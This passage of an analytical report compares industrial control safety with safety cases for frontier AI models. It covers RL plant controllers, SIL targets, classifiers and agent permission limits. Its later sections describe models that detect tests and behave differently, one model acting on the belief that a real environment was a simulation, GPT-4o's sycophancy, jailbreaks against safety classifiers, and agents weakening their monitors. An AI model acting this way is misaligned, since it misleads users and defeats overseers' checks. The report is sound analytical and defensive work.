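Google reported smaller savings than ENEOS but measured them with a better test. For three months at each site, the RL controller and Trane's rule-based controller ran on alternate days. Luo and colleagues discarded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The RL controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Trane had tuned its rules beforehand, so the saving over an average chiller plant may be larger. The trials ran between warm and cool seasons, and the RL controller saved least when demand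 was high, so savings might have been smaller over a full summer.

One of the savings also shows how online learning can complicate maintenance. A chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the main sensor on the supply pipe, so a setting of 45°F produced water at 43°F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which produced water at 45°F, the maximum allowed. If a technician then corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would produce water at 47°F, above the limit, until the controller adjusted. A routine calibration therefore changes the control system, possibly without the technician knowing.

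### Other closed-loop deployments

Meta took the same approach as ENEOS for its data centres. *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) explains that letting a policy learn in a live data centre could overheat the servers or breach service requirements. Meta instead trained the policy in a physics-based simulator, starting from historical conditions, and from 2021 used it to set the airflow in one pilot region. In 2024 Meta was extending the method to its other existing data centres.

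Yokogawa's next large project was at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several coordinated RL policies control the removal of acid gases. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) describes a three-phase rollout that again began with simulator training and a reliability review. The companies announced the savings while they were still evaluating the results.

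| Site | Where the policy learned | Reported saving | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS, butadiene column | Simulator | 40% of the steam for holding the liquid level | Earlier manual control |
| Google, two chiller plants | On site, with daily retraining | 9% and 13% of energy | Tuned rules on alternate days |
| Meta, one data-centre region | Simulator | 20% of fan energy, 4% of water | The original airflow control |
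| Aramco, acid gas removal | Simulator | 10–15% of amine and steam, about 5% of power | Not stated |

Learned control without RL is also spreading. The Chinese company 深度智控 (Shendu Zhikong) trains models under physical constraints and uses them to run cooling and production equipment. Its founder told the newspaper 经济参考报 (*深度智控*, 2026) that a large internet company let Shendu Zhikong optimise a data centre, and that after 17 days of work a test showed a 22–28% gain in efficiency. These are the company's own figures. In September 2026 it announced a funding round that included Aramco.

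On 19 November 2026, Yokogawa began selling a version of its main control system, CENTUM, with AI functions as standard (*「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売*, 2026). According to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an AI-written news summary, the RL policy runs inside the controller that handles the ordinary loops, and operators watch it on the same screens. In the 2022 test, the policy reached the control system through separate interface software. The new arrangement is simpler to install, but a fault in the controller could now stop both the policy and the loops that operators would fall back on.

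### How widely plants use RL

Most industrial loops use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which sets a valve according to the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) says PID dominates because it works reasonably well almost everywhere, needs no model of the process and is easy to tune. The most successful advanced method, model predictive control (MPC), uses a model to predict the effects of possible sequences of actions over the next minutes or hours, takes the first step of the best one and then repeats the calculation.

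In 2018, the industry committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control asked its members which methods had a high impact in practice. Samad, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *Industry Engagement with Control Research*, report the answers of the 66 who replied:

| Method | High impact now | High impact expected |
|---|---|---|
| PID control | 91% | 78% |
| Model predictive control | 62% | 85% |
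| Intelligent control | 24% | 59% |
| Adaptive control | 18% | 44% |

The survey did not list RL. It also asked experts, many of them academics, for their opinions rather than counting the loops that use each method. For MPC, a 2003 count found several thousand applications, mostly in refineries and chemical plants. RL installations are known from individual announcements, and as late as March 2023 Yokogawa presented ENEOS as the first plant in the world to formally adopt RL for direct control.

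Plants still have plenty of manual work that reinforcement learning might take over. Hiroshi Tanoguchi, a Yokogawa vice president, estimates in Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* that 50–70% of control points run automatically, though he stresses that no accurate survey exists. If he is roughly right, operators still handle the other 30–50%.

### What happened to adaptive control

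Industry has long experience with one kind of controller that learns in service. An adaptive controller keeps estimating how the process responds and adjusts its settings to match. Engineers developed the idea in the 1950s for aircraft, which respond differently at different speeds and altitudes. In November 1967, the adaptive controller on an X-15 rocket plane kept its corrections too strong while the aircraft oscillated during a descent from the edge of space. The aircraft broke up, killing the pilot, Michael Adams.

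Adaptive control spread to process plants after Karl Åström and Björn Wittenmark published a practical design, the self-tuning regulator, in 1973. Commercial products followed in the 1980s, but they could become unreliable when a plant ran steadily. To learn how a valve affects a process, the controller needs data from when the valve moves. Steady running provides almost no such data, so the controller's estimates can drift unnoticed until it overreacts to the next disturbance.

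Automatic tuning on request became common instead, and all the major vendors now supply tuning software. An engineer starts a short test, and the software moves the valve slightly and calculates PID settings from the response. The settings then stay fixed until someone requests another test. Like the ENEOS policy, the loop learns only when people choose.

Google's team found the same weakness in its training data. Trane's rules had kept many settings constant for months, so the first networks learned to predict energy use while ignoring the settings. The team chose the networks' inputs more carefully and then trained only on data from the RL controller's own varied actions, although it had about ten times as much data from the rules. Exploration solved the problem, but it is especially risky in a hazardous plant, which is a good reason to expect that RL in such plants will mostly learn offline,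 as adaptive control came to do.

### Why uptake has been slow

Certification does not explain why refineries use so much MPC and so little RL. Under IEC 61511, most of a process plant's ordinary control layer does not need certified controllers, and a policy trained offline also stays within the advice of TR 5469. MPC spread through refineries without having to be certified. Samad and colleagues contrast this with commercial aircraft, which still fly on PID loops, partly because certifying anything newer takes so long.

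The survey's results for adaptive control also run contrary to what the certification explanation predicts. Only 9% of respondents from the process industries rated adaptive control's impact as high, compared with 29% from aerospace, where certification is much stricter. These percentages represent only about three and four people, respectively, so they are weak evidence at most.

Owners still face an informal version of the burden, since they have to redo the hazard study, estimate how often the learner will cause trouble and persuade their own staff. Tanoguchi calls safety the great challenge and says many people doubt the AI's ability. His company checked the ENEOS model against Japanese government guidelines on AI reliability, which customers refer to in their own inspections. Managers from Yokogawa and the plant had served together on the committee that wrote guidelines of this kind.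 Few other plants would have that advantage.

The quality of existing controllers explains more. ENEOS deliberately left alone the loops that were running well, and *A Practitioner's Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Process Control Applications* concludes that RL is unlikely to replace PID or MPC. It concludes that RL is more promising for tuning controllers, advising operators during upsets and handling plant-wide disturbances such as weather changes. But if a third or more of control points are still manual, good controllers cannot be the whole explanation.

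For the manual points, the cost of a simulator matters. ENEOS and Yokogawa's project took 18 months from its start to the end of the first run. Google had no accurate simulator, so its system had to learn from about 300 data points a day, while building managers expected it to match the old controller within weeks. An owner therefore has to pay for a model or accept exploration on the real equipment. An owner who pays for the model can often use it for MPC too, which removes much of the reason to choose RL.

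Every site also needs skilled staff, which adds to the cost. Luo and colleagues found that no standard RL algorithm worked without major changes. Facility managers had never had to write their constraints down so precisely, and some combinations of constraints left the controller with no permitted action. At ENEOS, Yokogawa's staff commented on the plant's data daily. Samad and colleagues point out that a reactor with an output worth tens of millions of dollars a year can justify an on-site engineer to look after its controller. If such a reactor produces $30 million a year, a 1% improvement is worth $300,000. A building that spends $300,000 a year on cooling would save $27,000 to $39,000 if it matched Google's savings of 9% to 13%, which would not pay for an engineer.

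Liability is the explanation with the least evidence. At ENEOS, Yokogawa built the system and the plant's owner evaluated its safety, so the party that had to answer for an accident knew less than the builder about how the policy worked. That could deter a cautious owner, but owners are in the same position with much of the conventional equipment they readily buy.

The evidence favours an economic explanation for the limited use of RL in plants. Most control loops already run well enough, and for many of the others the likely gain does not cover the cost of a simulator and specialist staff. Hazardous plants that do adopt RL train it offline because exploration on the live plant would be unsafe.

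### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The new version of CENTUM will be a useful test of what has limited the use of RL, because it makes RL easier to install without changing the safety rules. If many owners switch the function on and still use it two years later, the difficulty of installing and maintaining RL was probably a major obstacle. If they leave it off even where operators still move valves by hand, the cost of simulators, small gains or distrust are more likely causes. Yokogawa would have to publish how many policies are controlling equipment, because sales figures don't show whether owners use the function.

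A direct trial could separate the benefit of RL from the benefit of automation. Engineers would build an MPC controller and an RL policy from the same simulator and run them on alternate days, as Google did with its RL policy and Trane's rules. They would also need to count the hours of work each required. If MPC achieved nearly the same saving for less work, owners would have good reason not to choose RL.

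Comparing industrial plants with data centres and commercial buildings would further test whether certification keeps RL rare in the plants, because cooling controllers in those buildings rarely have to satisfy a functional safety assessor. If RL remains rare in the buildings even after allowing for their smaller savings, strict standards cannot be the main cause. If it becomes common there while chemical plants with similar potential savings still avoid it, safety concerns become a more likely explanation.

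Abandoned projects may be the most informative, but companies rarely announce them. A survey could ask at what stage each one stopped. Projects that ended before anyone had a working simulator would support a different explanation from those that passed engineering review but that a manager then declined to approve. For the second group, researchers could ask whether an insurer or a lawyer had objected, which would provide the first real evidence on liability.

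## Setting safety targets and building a safety case for a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model may write software, answer medical questions and run experiments inside the company that built it. For a pressure vessel, engineers define the use, list the hazards, decide how much risk is tolerable, assign each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) and argue that the finished system meets those levels. Developers of frontier models now attempt most of these steps, with mixed success.

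### Defining the use

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that the procedure fails at its first step. A car manufacturer can state the conditions in which its car may drive itself. Developers of general-purpose models have defined no such conditions, and the number of possible applications makes the risks "intractable" to evaluate. She points out that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for approving vehicles in general. She proposes assessing each application separately and recording who uses the model, through what interface and whom it could harm.

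The remedy works for narrow uses. Suppose the vessel's owner uses a model to answer operators' questions about the plant's manuals. A wrong answer might lead an operator to set the outlet valve incorrectly. The owner can treat the model as providing no protection and count its errors as one more source of demands on the shutdown function. The owner would still need to know how often the model gives wrong answers, but the developer is better placed to measure that. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model as a component, but that developers do not currently supply one.

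The developer has a harder problem, because it sells the model for uses it cannot list. It could respond to Khlaaf by writing a safety case for each hazard instead of each use. A model that helps someone build a biological weapon is about equally dangerous whether the request comes through a tutoring app or a coding tool, so the developer can deal with that hazard once. Khlaaf objects that even a risk common to several fields can have different causes and consequences in each. Her objection is strong for everyday harms such as a wrong drug dose, which depend on who relies on the answer, but weaker for the mass-casualty hazards that developers concentrate on. However, a case for one hazard has to hold for every user, including hostile ones, which makes it much harder to test.

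### Listing the hazards

Developers identify hazards through workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, according to Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. He found no systematic method in their published frameworks. The hazard study used on the vessel would not transfer easily, since a conversation has no pressure or flow to combine with guidewords. Mylius instead tried system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which aviation and car engineers already use. It treats accidents as failures of control, where the controller may be a person, a team or a program:

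1. Analysts list the losses they want to avoid and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, with the commands and the feedback.
3. For each command, they ask whether it could cause a hazard by its absence, by its presence, by its timing or by its duration.
4. They work out what could bring about each of these cases.

For the command to close the vessel's inlet, step 3 would cover a valve that stays open, closes when it shouldn't, closes too late or reopens too soon.

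Mylius applied the method to a model that helps researchers inside an AI company, where automated monitors and human auditors are meant to stop it from leaking confidential code. Several of the causes he found lay outside the model. Security staff might lack the authority to shut it down against the wishes of research managers. The function that clears its memory might fail, with no one checking that it worked. An auditor might be persuaded by the model.

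Mylius's analysis is more a demonstration of STPA than a test of it. The published safety-case sketch he started from was never meant to be exhaustive, so the extra causes he found don't show that STPA finds more than another systematic method would. He also took the threat and its hazards as given, and looked for ways that an already identified loss could happen. The analysis may at least require only modest effort. He cites a Google pilot on service reliability in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects behind at least four major incidents. An earlier analysis would probably have prevented those incidents.

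No method can prove that a list of hazards is complete. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists eight ways a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could contribute to a catastrophe. The company bases its confidence that these eight are enough mainly on its own threat modelling. A plant's hazard team cannot prove its list complete either, but it can check the list against decades of accidents at similar plants.

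Khlaaf adds that AI developers tend to confuse safety with a model doing what people intend. A self-driving car meets a system requirement when it gets into the correct lane for its turn, but it needs a separate safety requirement not to make other drivers brake sharply on the way. Similarly, a model can follow its instructions perfectly and still harm someone outside the conversation.

### Setting a tolerable risk

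Developers of frontier models define serious harm but seldom state a tolerable frequency for it, such as the offshore platform's once in 10,000 years. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI estimates probability as well as severity for most of its risk categories and does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but it gives no number for those levels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer at 10% for expressing its risk tolerance at least partly in numbers. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), some researchers want thresholds based on likelihood and impact, but few organisations use them for AI.

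Anthropic rates risk in words. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Readers can't tell whether "low" means one in a thousand a year or one in a million, so they can't work out how reliable any safeguard has to be.

The protection-layer calculation would provide that figure if anyone had the inputs. Suppose people make 1,000 serious attempts a year to get a model's help with a mass-casualty attack, and one in 1,000 would end in an attack if the safeguards failed. Without safeguards, there would be one attack a year. If society tolerates one attack in 10,000 years, the safeguards may fail on at most 0.01% of attempts, which is the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4. But both inputs are guesses. If each could be wrong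 by a factor of ten in either direction, the permitted failure probability could be between 1% and 0.0001%, a range that runs from the border of SIL 1 and SIL 2 to beyond SIL 4.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) also argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that if the possible harm from an existential risk is practically unlimited, even a negligible probability produces an unlimited risk. They suggest the British rule of reducing risk "as low as reasonably practicable". This doesn't fully solve the problem, because no precaution is grossly disproportionate to an unlimited harm unless someone puts a limit on the harm or the probability.

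Developers also assess marginal risk, the risk their model adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that developers choose different baselines, which makes their results hard to compare. Anthropic used to commit to reducing its own models' absolute risk to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer includes this commitment, on the grounds that if one company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic still promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks, and its board must approve decisions that depend heavily on comparisons with competitors.

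A plant owner could not argue this way, because a leak at a neighboring plant does not make the owner's leak more tolerable. The argument is stronger for weapons assistance, because someone refused by one model may try another. But then the tolerable limit applies to the whole industry, and an authority would have to set it and divide it among the developers.

### How a capability threshold differs from a SIL

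Most developers use capability thresholds instead of a tolerable frequency. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published policies and describes these thresholds as points at which a specific ability would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. For example, a model would reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber security if it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help.

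OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, met this threshold. The company tightened security around the model and paused internal work that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. As intended, the threshold prompted more protection before anyone had proved the danger.

Feakins and colleagues describe such levels as a potential analogue of SILs. The two scales measure different things:

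| | Capability threshold | SIL |
|---|---|---|
| What it grades | What a model could do | How reliably a protection works |
| How people state it | A description of tasks | A range of failure probabilities |
| What a higher level means | More danger to protect against | Better protection |
| Main evidence | Tests of the model's abilities | Failure data, tests and rigorous development |

A capability threshold is part of the risk assessment that comes before setting a SIL. In the calculation above, a more capable model might raise the share of attempts that would end in an attack from one in 1,000 to one in 100. The safeguards could then fail on at most 0.001% of attempts, the strictest end of SIL 4. The SIL would thus specify how reliable the safeguards must be once the model crosses the threshold.

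Developers mostly leave out this second figure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a model at its High threshold. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approves of the proposed measures against misuse but says it is very unclear what level of assurance would be enough.

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the whole safety function, including every route to the model. A lapse at Anthropic left one route unprotected. The company uses classifiers, separate models that block requests for help with biological weapons. It began deploying models with this protection in May 2025, but the classifiers did not run on conversations with its contractors until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are probably less likely than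 the public to attempt an attack, so the added risk may have been small. But if 2% of dangerous requests arrive by a route without classifiers, the protection fails on at least 2% of dangerous requests, however well the classifiers work elsewhere.

Developers cannot simply adopt the SIL tables either. Khlaaf explains that software SILs rely on rigorous development, which assumes that design determines behaviour, but a learned model's design determines only how it learns. Feakins and colleagues want the industry to write standards for individual hazards, comparable to the ASILs for cars. Until it does, developers have to justify each safeguard by argument.

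### Arguing that the target is met

Clymer and colleagues' *Safety Cases* (2024), an early proposal for AI, lists sixteen arguments a developer might use. It rates each on how soon developers could make it, how much confidence it could give and whether it would still work for very powerful systems. None gets the top rating on all three. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, began work on safety cases the same year, and its researchers have since published sketches of particular cases. One argues that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks, and another that a company's controls would contain a model even if it tried to cause harm.

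Inability arguments, which claim that a model cannot cause the harm in question, are the simplest, but they stop holding as models improve. OpenAI could no longer make one for Astra at its Critical threshold. Anthropic (2026) judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Once an inability argument fails, the safety case has to rest on the safeguards or on the model's tendency not to misbehave, and either needs evidence of reliability.

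Feakins and colleagues make the more basic criticism that many AI safety cases cover a decision to release a finished model and argue that testers found no unacceptable behaviour. Aircraft, by contrast, are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. One published template attaches evidence to a claim that the system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but does not explain why the evidence is sufficient. Feakins and colleagues' own example divides the argument by hazard and then into development, deployment and the period after release. It is more complete, but its top claim, that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", includes no tolerable frequency, so an assessor could not say how much evidence would be enough.

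Cârlan and colleagues propose dynamic safety cases, which developers update using indicators measured while the system is in use, much as UL 4600 requires for driverless cars. The BIG argument, from the University of York, places the technical safety case within a broader one that includes ethical and social effects.

Developers have started to publish arguments of this kind. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of autonomous actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 sets out its claims in order: what experience with earlier models suggests, what tests of the model's behaviour found, and why the model could not have undermined those tests. Google DeepMind requires an internal body to approve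 a documented safety case before it deploys a model broadly, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. OpenAI writes a justification for accepting the remaining risk and includes foreseeable conditions under which it may no longer hold, as an assessor of the pressure vessel would expect.

The quality of the evidence varies. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

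Shared premises are another weakness. Several claims in Anthropic's August 2026 report depend on the premise that its models could not hide misaligned behaviour from the company's monitoring. If that premise is wrong, the claims fail together, as the tank's controller and supervisor would if their shared sensor failed. An assessor should therefore not treat the claims as independent.

### What 10,000 clean trials show

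Suppose a developer sends a model 10,000 dangerous requests and the safeguards block them all. By the rule of three, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 3 ÷ 10,000, or 0.0003. This is in the SIL 3 range for a function that acts on demand, but it still allows up to 300 failures per million dangerous requests.

The developer can run additional trials far more easily than the owner of a pressure vessel can. Three million trials without a failure would lower the bound to one in a million, and if each takes ten seconds, 10,000 copies of the model can finish them within an hour. But the bound applies after deployment only if real requests resemble the test requests and the model responds to both in the same way.

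Unlike a pressure surge, an attacker searches for weak points. One kind is a jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets past the safeguards. Suppose one wording in 10,000 works. The safeguards then have a 37% chance of passing all 10,000 trials, and an attacker who tries 10,000 wordings has a 63% chance of finding one that works. The attacker can then reuse or publish it, and the safeguards will fail almost every time against anyone who has it. As with any systematic failure, every copy of the model has the same flaw.

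Anthropic accepts in its policy that it cannot guarantee that its safeguards will stop attackers who keep adapting. Developers can hire skilled people to attack the model before release, which gives better evidence than testing it with a fixed list of requests. The result depends on the testers' skill and how long they try, and the formula includes neither.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. If it recognises 90% of the tests, only the other 1,000 trials are evidence of how it behaves when it believes the situation is real, and the bound rises to 0.003, or 3,000 failures in a million runs. If it recognises every test, no number of trials provides this evidence. OpenAI's middle tier for loss of control describes a model that can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, so a clean record in ordinary tests would be weak evidence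 that such a model is safe.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and take a real situation for a test. A letter from the office of US Representative Casar quotes Anthropic's account of an incident with its Mythos 5 model. The model worked out that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". The environment was real. More realistic tests make it harder for a model to behave well only when tested, but they do not prevent this error, and a model used to them might even become more likely to make it.

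Capability tests have a similar limit. OpenAI treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on what the model can do, because better tools or prompting may later improve the same model's performance. A model that fails to carry out an attack in 10,000 trials may succeed once it has better software.

Reviewing a random sample of real conversations avoids relying on tests that may differ from real use. If reviewers find no failures in 10,000 conversations, the bound of 0.0003 applies to ordinary use during that period, provided the reviewers would recognise a failure. This evidence is available only after release, and it is weakest for rare attacks. If one conversation in a million is a serious attempt at misuse, a sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including even one.

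## Applying change control, runtime limits and independent assessment to frontier models

A safety case covers one version of a system, and frontier model developers often replace versions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT. A plant owner would have had to carry out an impact analysis for each.

### What counts as a change

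New training changes a model's weights, the usual name for its parameters. Developers can also change the model's behaviour without touching the weights. They can edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation, or connect the model to new tools. How much to re-assess depends on what has changed:

| What changes | Example of an effect | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
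| Weights, through new training or fine-tuning | Any behaviour may shift, including behaviour the training did not target | Full test suite and a new safety review |
| System prompt | A line asking for warmth makes the model agree too readily | Behaviour tests, and the full suite if the line concerns safety |
| Memory function | Stored notes about a user steer later answers | Tests with many kinds of stored notes |
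| Tools and permissions | A model that could only describe a payment can now make one | New hazard study, even if the weights are the same |
| Safeguards and their thresholds | Fewer false alarms but more missed attacks | Repeat of the attack tests |

New tools are easy to overlook because the model stays the same. Connecting a model to a payment system is like connecting the pressure vessel to a new well, where the hazard study no longer describes the installation even though the controller hasn't changed.

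American state laws let developers decide which modifications to a model count as substantial. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. A large developer describes in its own safety framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. New York and Illinois use almost the same wording. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, adds that SB 53 does not define a "material modification" of the framework either. A developer that narrows its definition of a substantial modification therefore also judges whether that change to its framework is important enough to publish.

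### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings probably increased the sycophancy further, because users sometimes favour answers that agree with them.

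The automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to launch.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has a section on avoiding sycophancy, as the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025). An assessor working to IEC 61508 expects to trace each requirement to a test, and would have found no test for this one.

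The A/B test had a subtler weakness because it relied partly on the same kind of user ratings that had gone into the training reward. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up ratings by flattery will also do well in a trial that counts those ratings. This is a common-cause failure, as with the level sensor that the tank's controller and supervisor shared.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognized the model's sycophancy. It edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The rollback was faster than a vehicle recall but slower than a plant's shutdown valve, which closes in seconds.

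OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. It later admitted that its release notes contained too little information. Fortune reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback and compared them to find the cause. The comparison could not establish the cause because the weights had also changed, and a published version log would have been more useful.

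OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the user trials look good. It also concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". That fits what happened, but it means an impact analysis can do little to reduce retesting. As with the vessel's retrained policy, engineers have to repeat the full suite, which covers only the problems somebody thought to include.

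### Whether deployed models learn in service

Downes (2026) explains in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that developers normally train a language model and then freeze it. He was commenting on research by Jiajun Fan and colleagues into a model that adjusts its own weights. In their test, the model had to repair a deliberately broken version of itself by finding which of 27 billion parameters to change. Larger models were better at self-repair. A deployed model that did this would be an online learner in the strictest sense, and each repair would reduce the value of earlier test results.

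Products already on sale adapt more simply, by keeping notes. According to Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*, ChatGPT remembers details about its users and what they look up, and Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code records users' preferences and feedback. These notes don't change the model's weights or version number, but a note that a user dislikes being asked for confirmation could lead an agent to delete files without asking.

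Whether this counts as online learning depends partly on the definition. Although a developer could argue that the notes are only another input, like the pressure reading that a fixed policy receives, they persist, the model helps write them, and they differ for every user. The problem resembles that of the 5,000 cars that each learn individually, but with hundreds of millions of users.

Testing can cover some of this. Suppose a model misbehaves with 2% of the sets of notes that real users accumulate in its memory. A test suite that starts every conversation with an empty memory would never reveal the problem, but a sample of 150 randomly chosen sets would have a 95% chance of including at least one that causes it. In practice, OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad increase.

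### Classifiers as supervisors

A chatbot's closest equivalent to an industrial supervisor is a classifier that can stop an answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first design, in which one classifier checks the user's request and another checks the answer as the model writes it. The developers trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written description of permitted and forbidden content.

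That version refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to computing costs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested several replacements. The final one starts with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal signals, which takes almost no computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier that reads the request and the answer together, and the system combines their scores.

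Paid testers tried to get a model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious weakness if it got the model to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Production traffic refused |
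|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The cost reduction is clear. The gain in robustness is less certain, because the testers found only one serious weakness in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. At the earlier design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but would still have had a 12% chance of finding one or none. The drop in refusals is large compared with the original 0.38%, but smaller compared with the 0.073% refused by the team's own implementation of the earlier design.

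Unlike most industrial supervisors, a classifier can nearly always stop an answer safely. False alarms are therefore tolerable, but they are common. If one request in a million is a serious attempt at misuse, at least 499 of every 500 refusals affect harmless users. Many of these users may be scientists, since the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

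However, the probe has a disadvantage because it reads the internal signals of one particular model, whereas an industrial supervisor can operate regardless of how its controller works. Retraining may change what those signals mean, so each new version of the model needs a new probe, or at least new attack tests on the old one.

The two stages are not independent protection layers, because the second classifier receives only the exchanges that the probe escalates. If the probe fails to escalate 1% of dangerous exchanges, the system misses at least 1%, however good the second stage is. Cunningham and colleagues checked whether the parts fail together, and found that the scores of the probe and the external classifier were less closely correlated than those of two external classifiers. This is a good reason to combine the probe and the external classifier where both are active.

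The assumption most likely to fail is that the designers can express the hazard as a limit. Harmful text has no measurable margin like the tank's, so the evidence of safety consists of failed attacks, and it weakens as attackers improve. Nobody in the bounty programme found an attack that got the two-classifier system to answer all eight questions, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. An assessor should ask for the same kind of attack to be tried on the probe-based system.

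### Permission limits on agents

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by sending emails or running programs. Fixed software can restrict it to certain folders, websites or accounts, cap what it spends and require a person's approval for actions that cannot be undone. These limits are closer to industrial practice than classifiers are, because an assessor can read the program that enforces them.

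Limits on an agent's individual actions also have the same weakness as clipping a valve command. A limit of $100 per purchase does not stop an agent from making 100 purchases. The limit has to apply to total spending, just as the tank's supervisor has to track the level as well as the valve. Limiting a total does not help with other harms, since an agent allowed to send ten emails a day can do serious damage with one.

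The safe state is also less reliable for agents. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database may leave the database in a worse state than letting the agent finish, so designers need a recovery procedure, such as restoring a backup. Human approval works only while people read the requests, and someone who has approved 200 harmless actions in a day may not look closely at the next one.

Above all, the agent must have no way to change its own limits, just as the vessel's controller cannot move the trip point. AI agents have sometimes weakened the systems that monitor them. The program that enforces the permissions should therefore run under an account the agent cannot use, and any change to it should go through change control.

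### Who assesses, and how independently

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 grades an assessor's independence by the harm that could result:

| Possible consequence | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| Minor injury | Another person |
| One death, or serious permanent injury | Another person, or another department if the design is new or complex |
| Several deaths | Another department, or an outside organisation if the design is new or complex |
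| Very many deaths | An outside organisation |

The laws of California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. On the industrial scale, this would call for an outside organisation. Only Illinois requires one:

| Arrangement | Who examines | What they examine | Before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
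| California SB 53 | The developer | Its own catastrophic risks | Yes, with a published summary |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer, with a state office receiving reports | The same | Yes, with a published summary |
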